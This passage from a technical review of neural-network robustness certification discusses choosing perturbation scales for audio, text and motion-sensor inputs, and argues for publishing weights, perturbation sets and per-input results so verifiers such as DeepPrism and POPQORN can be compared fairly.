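Human perception seems a more natural scale, since an attacker usually wants to avoid notice. Researchers could measure the quietest noise that listeners can hear and the faintest change that viewers can see, then report certificates as multiples of those thresholds. But the thresholds would vary with the person, the screen, the playback volume and the shape of the perturbation. For example, a steady tone and a brief click with the same peak amplitude are not equally audible.

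Readers can see every changed word in a text, so changes should be judged by whether they preserve its meaning. Jia and colleagues based their substitutions on an earlier attack, and human judges found that the texts it altered kept their original labels. However, the judges saw examples that the attack produced, while the certificate covers every combination of replacements. If some combinations turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a certificate for that review guarantees that the model will misclassify those versions.

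For motion sensors, the sensor's own noise would be a better unit than human perception, because nobody looks at the raw readings. The noise would have to be measured separately for acceleration and rotation, since a single limit would treat two different physical quantities as the same. A useful scale for one task may therefore have no equivalent in another.

### Shared networks and inputs

Publishing the trained weights and the exact test inputs would remove much of the uncertainty in comparisons within a task. Lin and Hong have released their models, datasets and scripts, and Jia and colleagues their code, data and experiments. Ryou and colleagues and Ko and colleagues link to their code. The benefit shows on spoken digits, where the DeepPrism paper reproduces Prover's published rates before reporting its own.

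Others need the trained weights as well as the code, because results for seven-frame LSTMs vary so much that retraining may not reproduce them. They also need to be able to reproduce the perturbation set. For Jia and colleagues' reviews, this requires the synonym lists and the language model that filters them, because a different model would permit different replacements. Lin and Hong's method draws random samples to decide which neurons to split, so a repeat run may certify slightly different inputs even with the same weights.

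A shared set of networks could favour some verifiers over others, as the tests of ARC and POPQORN on the same reviews showed. A fair set would include networks trained in several ways, and researchers would need to replace them from time to time so that nobody tunes a verifier to a few familiar networks.

Publishing the result for every input would take little effort and be more useful than another summary statistic. With each input's label, prediction, certified radius and smallest successful attack, readers could calculate the mean radius, the certified rate at any perturbation size and the certified accuracy. Listing the margins that failed would also show how much of the difficulty with spoken commands comes from having 34 other possible labels.
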